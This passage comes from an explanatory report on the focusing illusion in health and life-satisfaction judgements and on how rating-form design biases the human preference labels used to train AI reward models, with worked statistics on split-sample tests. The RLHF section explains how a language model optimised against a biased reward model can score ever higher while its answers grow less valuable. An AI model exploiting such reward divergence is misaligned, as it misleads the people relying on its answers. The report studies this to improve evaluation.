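The two exercises also overlap. Adaptation is partly a shift of attention, so someone who thinks about it may realise that a paraplegic usually thinks about other things, and the adaptation exercise will then have corrected a focusing illusion. To separate the two effects, a researcher could ask people after each exercise how often they expect to think about the disability, as Wilson and colleagues did with the football game, and how bad they would feel when they did.

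People can also guess the purpose of an adaptation exercise more easily than that of a diary of ordinary activities. Someone who has just considered how people get used to misfortune can guess what kind of answer the researchers expect next. Part of the increase may therefore come from people trying to be helpful by giving that answer.

Even so, the experiments limit how much a simple version of the focusing illusion can explain. In the worked example, correcting the inflated weight removed far more of the judge's error than correcting the first-day score. If people judged disability that way, even a partly successful defocusing exercise should have had a larger effect than an adaptation exercise. In the experiments, the adaptation exercise had the larger effect. Healthy people may still give a disability too much weight, but there is little evidence that listing the other parts of life corrects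 this. If a health survey has room for only one exercise, the evidence favours adaptation.

### Trying it out, hearing from patients and taking time

Disability simulations, such as spending an hour in a wheelchair or wearing a blindfold, are meant to increase empathy but can backfire. Silverman, Gwinn and Van Boven (2015), in *Stumbling in Their Shoes*, found that they can lead people to think disabled people are less able to adapt, because the exercises draw attention to the difficulties of *becoming* disabled. Nario-Redmond, Gospodinov and Cobb (2017), in *Crip for a day*, measured mood, stereotypes and attitudes before and after two simulations, and warned that such exercises may strengthen stereotypes.

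Simulating a disability has the opposite effect to an adaptation exercise because it lets people vividly experience what the first day is like, but nothing of what follows. Someone who bumps into a door frame while blindfolded learns something true about the first hour of blindness, but the experience is a poor guide to the tenth year, when a blind person has learned to get around.

Patients can describe that tenth year. One simple way to pass on what they know is to say in the description of a health state how satisfied people living in it are. *Sick but satisfied* tested how much this information matters. People chose between a longer life in poor health and a shorter one in full health. They were more likely to choose the longer life when the description mentioned high satisfaction with health or life, and the shorter one when it mentioned low satisfaction with health.

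Mentioning low satisfaction made no significant difference when the state involved extreme pain, perhaps because people already assumed that anyone in extreme pain would be dissatisfied. If so, the extra line seems to work as information, changing answers when it contradicts or adds to what people would have guessed. It is also easy to include. Respondents' own life satisfaction generally didn't affect their choices, so a survey would not need to recruit especially contented or discontented people to avoid bias.

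Respondents who read a single line saying that patients are highly satisfied have nearly been told how good the health state is, and may value the satisfaction without thinking about the illness. A description of what patients do in a day, and how they feel while doing it, leaves more for respondents to judge. Researchers could compile one from answers to the Day Reconstruction Method.

They also have to decide which patients to quote. In *Happily hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) followed people with new colostomies for six months, starting a week after the operation. Patients with permanent colostomies adapted better than those waiting for a reversal, so a healthy person who heard only from the permanent group would get a more cheerful account of living with a colostomy. A patient's testimony would also differ between the second week and six months later. Averages for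 people at several stages, with some indication of how much they vary, would be harder to slant than one patient's story, but also easier to forget.

Loewenstein and Ubel's proposal for an informed panel of the public also gives its members time to deliberate. If people normally stop searching their memories too soon, more time should help them think of other things that matter. But someone who spends an hour with a description of dialysis may think only about dialysis. The football diary worked in a few minutes because it changed what students thought about. Deliberation is therefore more likely to help if the panel has something new to consider, such as accounts from patients or questions from people whose lives are different. It also takes by far the most resources of these remedies, including experts, a meeting and several hours of each person's time.

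Warning people about the focusing illusion is the easiest remedy and probably the weakest. Respondents who are told that people tend to exaggerate still don't know by how much in the case at hand. If they take the warning seriously, they can only lower their estimate by an arbitrary amount, and may lower it too far. Warnings also have a poor record of reducing splitting bias. Adding an example, such as the difference between the predicted and reported moods of dialysis patients, would give people some idea of the size of the mistake, though that would be closer to informing them than to warning them.

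### When a correction is only a push

All these remedies change what people are thinking about just before they answer, which is also how the focusing illusion arises. A critic can say that an adaptation exercise replaces one slanted question with another, because people concentrate on the wheelchair before the exercise and on getting used to the wheelchair afterwards, without being shown a whole life in either case.

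The choice of exercise can also favour one side in a policy dispute. An adaptation exercise makes illness seem less bad, which lowers the estimated benefit of curing it. Some researchers worry about adaptation for this reason. *Effect of adaptive abilities on utilities, direct or mediated by mental health?* found signs that patients' ability to adapt indirectly affects the values they give to their health. It noted that such values weaken the case for treatment, and called for a discussion about whether to compensate for adaptation. So some researchers are trying to get the public to take adaptation into account, while others are considering removing its effect from patients' answers.

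*The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* argues that "adaptation" covers many different processes, including coping strategies and support from other people, and that these can be helpful or harmful. A man who takes up wheelchair basketball and one who stops expecting visitors may both become less unhappy. An exercise in which judges consider only whether feelings fade does not distinguish between these two cases.

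The objection is a good reason not to assume that a changed answer is a better one, but it doesn't show that all answers are equally good. When people predict how they or others will feel, researchers can compare the predictions with what people in the situation report, as Wilson and colleagues did in their third experiment. Their diary also made students predict less happiness after wins and less unhappiness after losses, so it did more than cheer them up.

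But the football experiments could not show whether the diary helped people tell events that matter from events that don't. By Monday the game had made no reliable difference to anyone's happiness, so a student who answered "no change" to every question would have looked very accurate. A fair test must also include circumstances with lasting effects, such as chronic pain. The table gives invented figures for a test of two exercises, using predictions about paraplegia and chronic pain.

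| Loss of well-being | Paraplegia | Chronic pain | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by people with the condition | 0.5 | 2.5 | – |
| Predicted without an exercise | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| Predicted after exercise A | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Predicted after exercise B | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

Exercise A lowers every prediction by a point, which improves an answer about paraplegia but spoils an accurate one about pain. Exercise B corrects the mistake about paraplegia and leaves the accurate answer about pain unchanged. A researcher who tested the exercises only on paraplegia would think them equally good. Depression would be an even harder test, because people without it may underestimate how bad it is, in which case a good exercise should make their predictions gloomier.

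Comparing judges' ratings with patients' can also mislead. *What would it be like for me and for you? (2009)* points out that studies of accuracy typically mix up whether the judge has the condition with whether the judge is thinking about their own life or someone else's. If patients rate themselves and healthy people rate a stranger, some of the gap may come from ordinary optimism about oneself, which may also have affected ratings in the California study. An exercise that closed the whole gap would then have overcorrected. Researchers can check for this by also having healthy people predict for themselves and patients rate other patients' lives.

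Reported feelings can't show whether people value something correctly. If an adaptation exercise makes someone less willing to give up years of life to avoid paraplegia, she may have corrected a false belief about how she would feel. She may also have stopped thinking about things she still cares about, such as being able to carry her children upstairs. One way to tell is to show her both answers, explain what patients report about their moods, and ask which answer she wants to keep and why. If she keeps the new one because she had expected to be miserable, the exercise has helped her. If she goes back to the old one because she never based it on mood, the researcher should use the old one.

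## Collecting human judgements to train and evaluate AI

People who rate an AI assistant's answers have to combine many qualities, such as accuracy, warmth and length, into one verdict, much as someone judging a life has to combine its many parts. Developers use these verdicts to train the language models that write the answers and to decide which of two models is better. If the rating form draws attention to one quality, raters may give it too much weight, and training can then lead the model to overemphasize that quality even in answers that no rater sees.

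### From comparisons to a reward model

Nobody can rate every answer that a language model produces during training, so developers train a second model, which they call a reward model, to predict what people would prefer. They usually work in three steps:

1. Raters read pairs of answers and choose the better one in each pair.
2. The reward model gives every answer a score. Developers adjust it until its scores make the raters' choices as probable as possible.
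3. Developers adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model.

Turning scores into probabilities requires a formula, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes it as treating people's choices as noisy signs of a difference in quality. If the two answers have scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(rater chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

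Equal scores give A a 50 percent chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead gives it a 73 percent chance. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) describe the usual way to fit the scores in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Each comparison adds a penalty of −log P, where P is the probability the formula gave to the rater's choice, and training minimizes the total penalty.

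In a made-up example, answer A scores 8 for accuracy and 4 for warmth, while answer B scores 6 and 7. A rater who gives accuracy a weight of 0.7 and warmth 0.3 values A at 6.8 and B at 6.3, so the formula gives A a 62 percent chance of being chosen. Suppose the form first asks how warm each answer is, and this makes the rater weight the two qualities equally. A is then worth 6.0 and B 6.5, and the chance of choosing A falls to 38 percent.

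That is a large shift. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024), a paper on surveys in which people choose between profiles such as political candidates, offers a formula for it. The formula multiplies the weight on the less salient of two attributes by a factor δ, then rescales both weights to add up to 1. To make the weights in the example equal, δ would have to be 0.43, so the question about warmth would have to cut the weight on accuracy by more than half before rescaling. With a milder δ of 0.8, warmth gets a weight of 0.35 and A is still favored, though its chance of winning drops to 56 percent. B overtakes A only when the weight on warmth passes 0.4.

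Adding raters doesn't remove the shift if they all fill in the same form. With 100 raters, the share choosing A would usually land within about 10 points of 38 percent, and with 10,000 raters, within about one point. The extra raters make the estimate more precise but don't bring it closer to 62 percent.

The third step can make the problem worse. Answer C in the table scores two points lower than B on accuracy and three points higher on warmth, which is also how B differs from A.

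| Answer | Accuracy | Warmth | Value at 0.7 and 0.3 | Learned score at 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| C | 4 | 10 | 5.8 | 7.0 |

A language model that moves from A to B to C seems to improve at every step, while its answers become less valuable to the raters.

Wu produced a similar divergence by deliberately swapping a share of the labels in an existing dataset. Wu trained reward models on the result and had each one pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. A reward model trained on the unswapped labels, not a panel of people, judged the picks. With half the labels swapped at random, the picks were no better than chance, yet the scores from the model making them kept rising as it had more answers to choose from. With 10 percent swapped, accuracy on the usual check fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

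Wu also found that swapping labels on close pairs did far more damage than swapping the same number on clear ones. A shift in attention would mostly affect close pairs too, since an answer that is both more accurate and warmer wins however raters weigh the two qualities. But Wu swapped 30 percent of all labels in that test, which is probably more than one question about warmth would change.

### What raters can see and what they must imagine

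A rater comparing two answers can read both in full. They don't have to imagine an unfamiliar life or predict how someone would adapt to it, so the main risk is that they give one quality too much weight.

Accuracy is a partial exception, because raters can see an answer's claims on the screen but not whether they are true. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in several languages, raters had to search online to check for invented claims, which took time. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that overall preference scores reflected many kinds of error but under-represented factual mistakes and inconsistency, and that an assertive tone distorted raters' judgements of errors. A rater who mistakes a confident answer for an accurate one may be giving accuracy the right weight but misjudging how accurate the answer is, much as a healthy person can misjudge how bad dialysis feels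 without giving it too much weight.

Some tasks require raters to imagine the reader of the text they are judging. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six people compared answers to coding requests on behalf of a user they knew only from a short description. They answered seven questions, on topics such as clarity, tone and mental effort, before giving an overall preference. If the conversational account of order effects is right, that preference may have been partly a summary of those seven topics. The study didn't vary the order, so it can't show whether this happened.

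Raters have to imagine much more when the question is about a way of living. A rater might be asked whether it is good for a widower to talk every evening to an AI companion, a chatbot designed to act as a friend. As with the paraplegic stranger, the rater may know nothing else about his life. They could judge the arrangement too harshly by dwelling on a loneliness that no machine can cure, or too favourably by dwelling on one delightful first conversation. The studies of paraplegia and dialysis give a reason to expect such errors, but they were about illness, so they don't provide an estimate of how large the errors would be here.

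Researchers could at least compare the everyday moods of people who use companions with those of similar people who don't. Finding similar people would be difficult, since loneliness may lead people to use companions.

Even that comparison is impossible for rules about future systems. Nobody lives under those rules yet, so researchers can't check raters' predictions as they checked the football fans'. A developer might ask raters whether an assistant should report a user who seems to be planning a crime. The question makes raters think of a criminal, but most people living under the rule would be asking about homework and recipes, and some of them might stop confiding in the assistant. The rule might still matter a great deal even if it rarely applied, just as being able to climb stairs matters to people who seldom think about it.

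In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that unstable answers are most likely on abstract, unfamiliar questions about values. They accept that people often have stable preferences between two texts when one is clearly better.

### How the task changes the labels

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, ran an experiment on the design of rating forms. They randomly assigned 917 Americans to five versions of a task in which people marked tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Every version used the same 3,000 tweets and the same definitions.

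| Version of the task | Marked as hate speech (%) | Marked as offensive (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8 | 51.6 |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2 | 58.5 |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5 | 54.4 |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8 | 59.0 |

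In three of the four comparisons of order, people used a label more when they were asked about it first, and in the fourth, order made almost no difference. Either attention or tiredness might explain this. Kern and colleagues suspected that people got tired when they had to go through all their tweets a second time. The single screen produced the fewest labels of either kind, perhaps because people could move on after one click.

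Kern and colleagues then trained a separate model on the labels from each version. On offensive language, models trained on two-screen labels made similar predictions (agreement of 0.86 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect), while the single-screen model agreed with them less (0.68 to 0.75). The form of the task therefore affected the models as well as the labels. But models did no better on test labels from their own version than on labels from other versions, as we would expect them to if the model trained on each version had learned a distinct standard.

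Developers also have to choose between scores and comparisons. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) describes both. Raters either score each answer independently, or compare two answers and say which is better or that they are equal. As with Hsee's scarf and coat, seeing options together can change which features count. Most raters in *PARIKSHA* found comparisons easier, partly because they didn't have to evaluate every aspect of an answer in detail. This is also a weakness, because an aspect that a rater skips gets no weight.

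Asking people to score several qualities at once has a different drawback, a likely halo effect. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024) compared people who rated criteria one at a time with people who rated them together, and found that the scores varied less when people gave them together.

#### Changing the question

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues directly tested the effect of question wording, using a simple game in which a vehicle makes a delivery. They taught people how many points each event was worth, then showed them pairs of short routes. A route could look good because it earned many points on the stretch shown, or because the driver made the best available moves. They asked one group "Which path do you prefer?", another which path had better immediate outcomes, and a third which path reflected better decision-making.

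The question about immediate outcomes led people to base their choices slightly more on the points earned in the clip. The question about decision-making had no statistically significant effect. Each group had only nine people, and the statistical test treated each choice, rather than each person, as a data point, so a few people with unusual habits could have produced the difference. In a follow-up with ten people per group and an element of chance in the game, a new question significantly shifted choices towards a standard the researchers hadn't been aiming for.

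Displaying a number had a stronger effect. About 40 people per group saw either the points each route had earned or a measure of how far its moves fell short of the best ones, and a control group saw neither. Nobody told the people who saw a number to use it, but their choices agreed with it more. This is close to what the focusing illusion would predict, though the display also gave people information they would have struggled to work out themselves.

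#### Asking the same rater again

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where one person had rated nearly the same thing more than once. They used PRISM, a public dataset of conversations between people and 21 language models, and PluriHarms, in which people rated how harmful various requests were. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20 percent of the matched pairs in PRISM and 36 percent in PluriHarms. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100.

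Another person rated the same neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West was a good role model twice, giving it 87 points on one occasion and 54 on the other. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the answer could seem either balanced or evasive, depending on which interpretation stood out at the time. If so, this would be a change in attention weights, but nobody recorded what the rater was thinking. The researchers sorted 44 such repeated ratings into types, classifying 14 as preferences constructed on the spot and 25 as reflecting no real preference. They had picked these 44 because the scores differed, so the counts don't show how common either type is.

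In PluriHarms, more inconsistent raters judged requests to be about 13 points less harmful on average, and leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that averaging ratings may not remove the problem. However, the scale could explain part of the pattern, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

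#### Asking raters what mattered

Wu's experiment with 50 raters suggests that asking people to explain their choices is a poor way to find out the weights. After some comparisons, raters saw the answer they had rejected, labelled as their choice, and were asked to justify it. They didn't object in 91 percent of 200 such trials, though 40 percent of the raters showed some sign of having noticed. Some gave reasons that fitted only the answer they had rejected. The original labels were recorded before the swap, so the experiment doesn't show that those labels were wrong.

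In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared what people said they wanted with how they rated answers. The 1,396 PRISM participants first said how important seven qualities were to them, then rated 29,347 answers in total. Their ratings were related at least as strongly to features the survey never mentioned, such as length, formatting and refusal language, as to simple measures of the seven qualities taken from the text.

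People who said they cared more about a quality still favoured answers from models that other participants considered strong on it, so the text measures may have missed what people meant. Concrete requests were more informative about length. People who asked for shorter answers in their comments gave length less weight in their ratings, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation.

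Importance ratings also changed with the setting. Before the conversations, participants rated the importance of an assistant reflecting their values at 54 out of 100 on average, and factual accuracy at 89. When they later explained why they chose an answer, values rose to 67 and accuracy fell to 79. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention, because most of the conversations were about values or controversial subjects by design, and participants could skip a quality that didn't apply. Accuracy may also have mattered less to the choice when the answers seemed equally accurate.

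#### Suggestions, and judges that aren't people

Some developers show raters a model's suggested label. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a preregistered experiment with 410 people, such suggestions moved people's labels towards the model's. They also made people more confident, but no faster. Evaluating the model against the resulting labels inflated its score, for some categories by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

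The form also influences the answers when a language model replaces the human raters. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) had several OpenAI models compare business models. Their answers shifted when the researchers swapped the order of the two texts, and many also changed depending on whether the criteria were presented separately or together. These shifts are weak evidence about human attention, because language models and people could give similar results for different reasons.

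These experiments show that layout, wording, displayed numbers and suggestions can change labels, and that raters sometimes contradict themselves, but none of them tests the focusing illusion itself. A direct test would draw randomly chosen raters' attention to one quality, estimate how much more weight they gave it, and compare that weight with how much the quality matters to people who rely on the answers. Such a study may not exist yet. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues came closest, because they knew what every event in their game was worth, but they aimed to bring choices closer to a chosen standard.

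### Rubrics and deliberate attention

Developers often want to change what raters attend to. If raters overlook factual errors and reward length when given no guidance, directing their attention to the facts corrects how they weigh the two. Developers can do this with a rubric, a written list of criteria for a good answer.

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had experts write two to ten yes-or-no checks for each request. For a request to plan a walking tour for elderly people, the checks would include rest breaks and accessible routes, which someone comparing two lively itineraries might not think about. The experts wrote the checks before seeing any answers, so a striking difference between two answers couldn't determine what they listed.

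Zhang and colleagues then tested rubrics on 1,147 comparisons. Ordinary reward models did about as well as chance, and specialised judges that wrote their own rubrics were right about 58 percent of the time. Judges using the experts' rubrics were much more accurate, by a margin the researchers put at 27 percent. The researchers had deliberately kept difficult cases, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, so rubrics would probably help less in everyday comparisons. In *ResearchQA* (2025), which covers scholarly questions, a rubric improved the best model judge only modestly. The judge agreed with people less often than people agreed with each other, and the rubric narrowed this gap from 12.7 to 9.6 percentage points.

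Judges can agree with one another because they follow the same rubric, even if its weights don't match what readers care about. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics made model judges agree more with one another but didn't make them agree more with people.

In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) used essays scored under two rubrics. Under one, raters were supposed to ignore spelling and other conventions, while under the other they scored conventions separately. A thoughtful essay with poor spelling could do well under the first and badly under the second without any rater making a mistake. The researchers also added examples and context to the instructions for model judges. For scores on the ideas in one set of essays, this raised GPT-4o's agreement with people from 0.47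 to 0.55, on a scale where 1 means the same ranking, but left Llama's at 0.55. More complex rubrics tended to reduce agreement.

A rubric can also give one quality too much weight, which is the error it is meant to prevent. If it has five checks on tone and one on accuracy, and the score is the share of checks passed, tone gets five-sixths of the weight because it was split into more checks. People can see this imbalance by reading the rubric and object to it. An accidental focusing illusion is harder to spot, because a form that happens to ask about warmth first doesn't record any extra weight that raters gave to warmth as a result.

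Some developers go further and state the weights in the question. For *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025), online workers had to choose the answer that better matched a "preference vector" of 0.7071 for helpfulness and 0.7071 for appropriate length. The two qualities explicitly count equally, but it is doubtful that people can apply such numbers consistently, especially when paid one cent per comparison. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) as evidence that raters also use considerable discretion when applying written principles, and that their judgements often differ.

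Someone still has to choose the weights. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) asks whether correcting people's answers presupposes "true" values that may not exist, and warns that developers could use corrections to remove inconvenient feedback. It is easy to defend a rule that a medical assistant's wrong dose outweighs its kind tone. But users, their families and the developer may reasonably disagree about how much honesty should outweigh comfort in an AI companion, and if the developer writes the rubric, the developer's view prevails.

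### Design choices and their costs

A developer who wants raters' own overall preferences should ask for them before any question about particular qualities. The overall choice may then influence the later scores, so it is safer to get those scores from different raters, though this means hiring more people. Using a separate screen for each quality also takes longer. In Kern and colleagues' experiment, it doubled the maximum number of screens from 50 to 100.

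If the developer already knows what should count, a rubric is the better choice. Writing a good one takes time. In *RubricBench*, two people independently drafted the checks for each request and a senior reviewer combined them. Even a careful rubric will leave something out. Asking people who haven't seen the rubric an open question about the overall answer can reveal what is missing.

Randomising the order in which answers appear takes almost no effort and can affect the results. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) asked workers whether AI systems' answers to job tasks were acceptable, and found that acceptance fell as tasks got longer. The estimated slope was about a third shallower in the data collected after the researchers began randomising the order, though the two waves of data may have differed in other ways, so the order may not account for the whole change. Randomising spreads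 the effect of a preference for the first answer evenly across the answers, but it doesn't correct for a form that makes every rater think of warmth.

Training raters has a larger effect than rewording a question, but it demands more of them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught groups of ten people to judge routes by a particular standard, and their choices moved clearly towards it. When people applied the training to a new game, only the simpler standard carried over. Those taught the harder standard also reported more trouble concentrating. The researchers favour fatigue as the explanation, but people's untrained choices were already close to the harder standard, which left less room for improvement.

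Long sessions may also change which answers raters prefer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that raters under sustained psychological strain come to prefer answers that offer unconditional validation. This hypothesis still needs testing, and shorter sessions would mean recruiting and training more raters.

Repeating a small share of the comparisons, some in different words, gives an early warning that raters' judgements are unstable. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend this because it takes less work than checking everything. However, each repeat takes a judgement that could have covered a new pair of answers, and repeats can't reveal a bias that stays the same every time. It is easier to stop showing raters a model's suggestions, since these saved no time in the experiment with 410 people.

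Raters can label thousands of answers in a few days, but when a question asks them to imagine a situation, such as living with an AI companion, a developer would have to follow actual users for months to learn what it is like. For rules that nobody lives under yet, a developer can describe an ordinary week under each rule as well as the rare emergency, and word the question in several ways. If the majority changes with the description, training on the answers to only one version would hide that disagreement in the reward model.

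## Testing whether the questions created the answer

In a split-sample test, researchers give randomly chosen halves of a sample different versions of a question to see whether the questionnaire shaped the answers. They need both versions because a single set of answers can't show what the same people would have said to a different questionnaire. In January 2019, for example, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked half its respondents about the availability of jobs in their area and the other half about "good" jobs. Because respondents were assigned to a version at random, Pew could attribute the gap between the two sets of answers to the wording.

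### Setting up the test

The same steps work for a survey and for a task in which raters compare an AI assistant's answers.

1. Name the feature that might get too much weight. In a survey of patients it might be health. On a rating form that opens with a question about warmth, it would be warmth.
2. Write two versions that differ only in whether people think about that feature before they give their overall judgement. If one version also has a longer introduction, that could explain any difference.
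3. Assign people to versions at random. In a rating task, this means assigning raters and not single comparisons, since someone who has just answered a question about warmth may still have it in mind for the next pair.
4. Before collecting any answers, write down which outcome to compare, the smallest difference worth detecting and how many people that requires.
5. Collect all the answers, compare the groups on that outcome and report the result whatever it is.

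Without step 4, researchers can easily find an effect that isn't there. Someone who compares three outcomes in each of five age groups runs 15 tests. If the tests were independent and the versions made no difference, the chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5 percent threshold would still be 54 percent. Collecting data until a result becomes significant also makes false positives more likely. Klein and colleagues avoided both problems by recording their plans before they began and having other researchers review them.

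Rating tasks also need many raters, because labels from the same person are not fully independent. Suppose 20 raters each make 100 comparisons, and 5 percent of the variation in their choices comes from lasting differences between raters. The 2,000 labels then carry about as much information as single labels from 336 different people, since 2,000 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.05) ≈ 336.

### Averages, correlations and weights

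A test by Angelini, Bertoni and Corazzini, in *Unpacking the Determinants of Life Satisfaction*, shows why the choice of outcome matters. They gave 342 people in Italy, mostly students, one of three questionnaires, each ending with a rating of life in general from 1 to 10. The six areas of life were income, family, work or study, friends, romantic relationships and health.

| What came before the life question | People | Average | Standard deviation |
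|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about areas of life | 101 | 7.02 | 1.73 |
| A sentence listing the six areas | 101 | 7.08 | 1.75 |
| Ratings of satisfaction with each area | 140 | 7.52 | 1.25 |

Reading the list made no detectable difference. Rating the areas raised the average by half a point and brought people's answers closer together.

The questionnaire may not explain all of that rise, because the groups differed in other ways. About 91 percent of those who saw nothing about areas of life were under 30, compared with 65 percent of those who rated them. Random assignment would very rarely produce such a large gap, but the effect remained after adjusting for age and other characteristics. When 127 people from the two groups that hadn't rated the six areas returned after 20 days and did so, their life ratings also rose by about half a point. But nobody answered the version without the areas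 twice, so some of this rise could come from being asked again.

Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average, as they probably did in the dating experiments. Researchers can look for this by comparing groups they chose in advance. Deaton and Stone, for instance, found that political questions moved different groups' life evaluations in different directions.

Angelini and colleagues found a larger rise among people in poor health. They suggested that rating all six areas had reminded these people of the rest of their lives and so weakened a focusing illusion. But only about 36 people in this comparison had not reported good health. Some of them may also have been in a low mood at the first survey, rated both their health and their lives lower as a result, and felt better by the second.

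A change in correlation can reveal shifts that cancel out in the average, but correlations also depend on how spread out the answers are. With one feature,

r = b × s(feature) / s(life),

where b is the regression weight, meaning how many points the life rating rises for each extra point on the feature, and s is the standard deviation. Suppose health has a weight of 0.3 and its ratings have a standard deviation of 1.6. With the spread of life ratings in the plain Italian questionnaire, the correlation is 0.3 × 1.6 / 1.73, or 0.28. With the narrower spread among people who rated all six areas, it is 0.38, even though health has the same weight.

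Researchers who want to know whether the weight itself changed can fit an equation to both groups at once:

L = a + bF + cV + d(F × V).

L is the overall rating, F is the person's score on the feature, and V is 0 for the plain version and 1 for the version that mentions the feature first. The feature's weight is b in the plain version and b + d in the other, so d is the change in weight. In the report's worked example, where attention raised the weight on health from 0.1 to 0.4, d would be 0.3. When raters choose between two AI answers, F can be the difference in warmth between the answers, as judged by other people, and the equation predicts the chance that a rater chooses one of them.

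Regression weights have weaknesses of their own. If healthy people also tend to be rich, the data may not show clearly how much of their satisfaction comes from health and how much from income. Careless answers about the feature push its weight towards zero. A changed weight could also mean that people understood the overall question differently.

The timing of the questions can also affect how closely the answers agree. Among the Italians who returned, satisfaction with the six areas explained 17 percent of the variation in their life ratings from 20 days earlier, but 59 percent in the ratings they gave straight afterwards. The weight on health rose from 0.07 to 0.16, while the weight on romantic relationships fell from 0.08 to 0.05. Angelini and colleagues interpreted the closer match as a sign that the later life ratings were more valid. But a good mood on the day, or a habit of choosing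 high numbers, would also make ratings from the same session agree. Measuring the feature on a separate day for both groups would remove this difference in timing.

### Testing a change in correlation

The 1991 relationship study, in which the correlation was 0.67 with the relationship question first and 0.32 with the life question first, had about 50 people in each group. To test whether two correlations like these differ by more than chance, researchers first put them on a different scale. Correlations can't go above 1, and they vary less from sample to sample as they approach it, so a gap of 0.1 means more between 0.8 and 0.9 than between 0.1 and 0.2. Fisher's transformation stretches the scale to allow for this:

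r′ = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)).

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For the relationship study,

- 0.67 becomes ½ × ln(1.67 / 0.33) = 0.811
- 0.32 becomes ½ × ln(1.32 / 0.68) = 0.332.

The difference between the transformed correlations, known as q, is 0.479, or about 0.48. Its standard error, which measures how much q would typically vary by chance, depends only on the group sizes:

√(1/(50 − 3) + 1/(50 − 3)) = 0.2063.

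Dividing q by its standard error gives z = 0.479 / 0.2063 = 2.32. Preacher (2002) explains in *Calculation for the test of the difference between two independent correlation coefficients* that a two-sided test conventionally counts values beyond 1.96 in either direction as significant. If the order of the questions made no difference, a z at least this far from zero would occur about 2 percent of the time. The result is therefore significant, but the 95 percent confidence interval for q is wide, running from 0.07 to 0.88.

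### How many people the test needs

A study's *power* is its chance of producing a significant result if the effect really is a given size. For 80 percent power at the 5 percent level, each group needs about

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) / q)² + 3

people. The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the choice of 80 percent power. *Power Analysis for Independent Correlations* documents a function in the programming language R that does this calculation.

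| q | Example of a change this size | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.32 to 0.67 | about 71 |
| 0.20 | 0.32 to 0.49 | about 395 |
| 0.10 | 0.32 to 0.41 | about 1,570 |

With 50 people per group, the 1991 study had only about a 64 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it found. If the true q was 0.10, the chance was about 8 percent. A study of that size needs an observed q above 0.40 to reach significance, so any significant result would have exaggerated a true q of 0.10 at least fourfold, and about one in ten would have pointed in the wrong direction.

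Small studies therefore give a misleading picture if journals mostly publish those with statistically significant results. This may partly explain why 21 of Klein and colleagues' 28 replications found smaller effects than the originals. Their replication of the relationship study had thousands of people per group and found a q of −0.07.

A small study that finds no effect isn't strong evidence either. Among the 470 people who answered the relationship questions before any other task, the confidence interval for q ran from −0.18 to 0.18, which includes an effect of 0.10. The AEA RCT Registry, a public record of experiments, lists a question-order study on satisfaction with public services that had 229 people in each group. A study of that size has an 80 percent chance of detecting a q of about 0.26, but a much smaller chance of detecting one of 0.10.

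Comparing averages takes a similar number of people. *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth* describes an experiment in which people said what level they would like to reach on a scale from 0 to 10. Those who read the usual description of a ladder chose 8.39 on average, and those who saw the question without the ladder chose 8.87. Detecting a difference of that size (a Cohen's d of 0.36) with 80 percent power would take about 121 people per group.

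### Deciding which version is right

The ladder experiment shows that people's answers depend on the wording, but it doesn't show which wording better reflects the life they want. The ladder might distract people by making them think of status, or it might remind them of something they care about.

Deaton and Stone (2012) explain in *Happiness puzzles* that a correlation can't be used both to show that a measure of well-being works and to show how much something contributes to well-being. It would therefore be circular to choose whichever version gives health a stronger relationship with life satisfaction on the grounds that health obviously matters. The same objection applies to treating the stronger relationships in the Italian experiment as proof of validity.

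Gallup corrected its ladder scores for the effect of asking about politics first, and the correction raised the 2008 average from 6.5 to 6.8. To check the method, Gallup estimated scores for people in 2009 and 2010 who had not heard any political questions, and the estimates came close to their actual scores. This showed that Gallup could predict what people say when nobody asks about politics first. The argument for preferring those answers is a separate one, that a few questions about politics can't have made people's lives that much worse.

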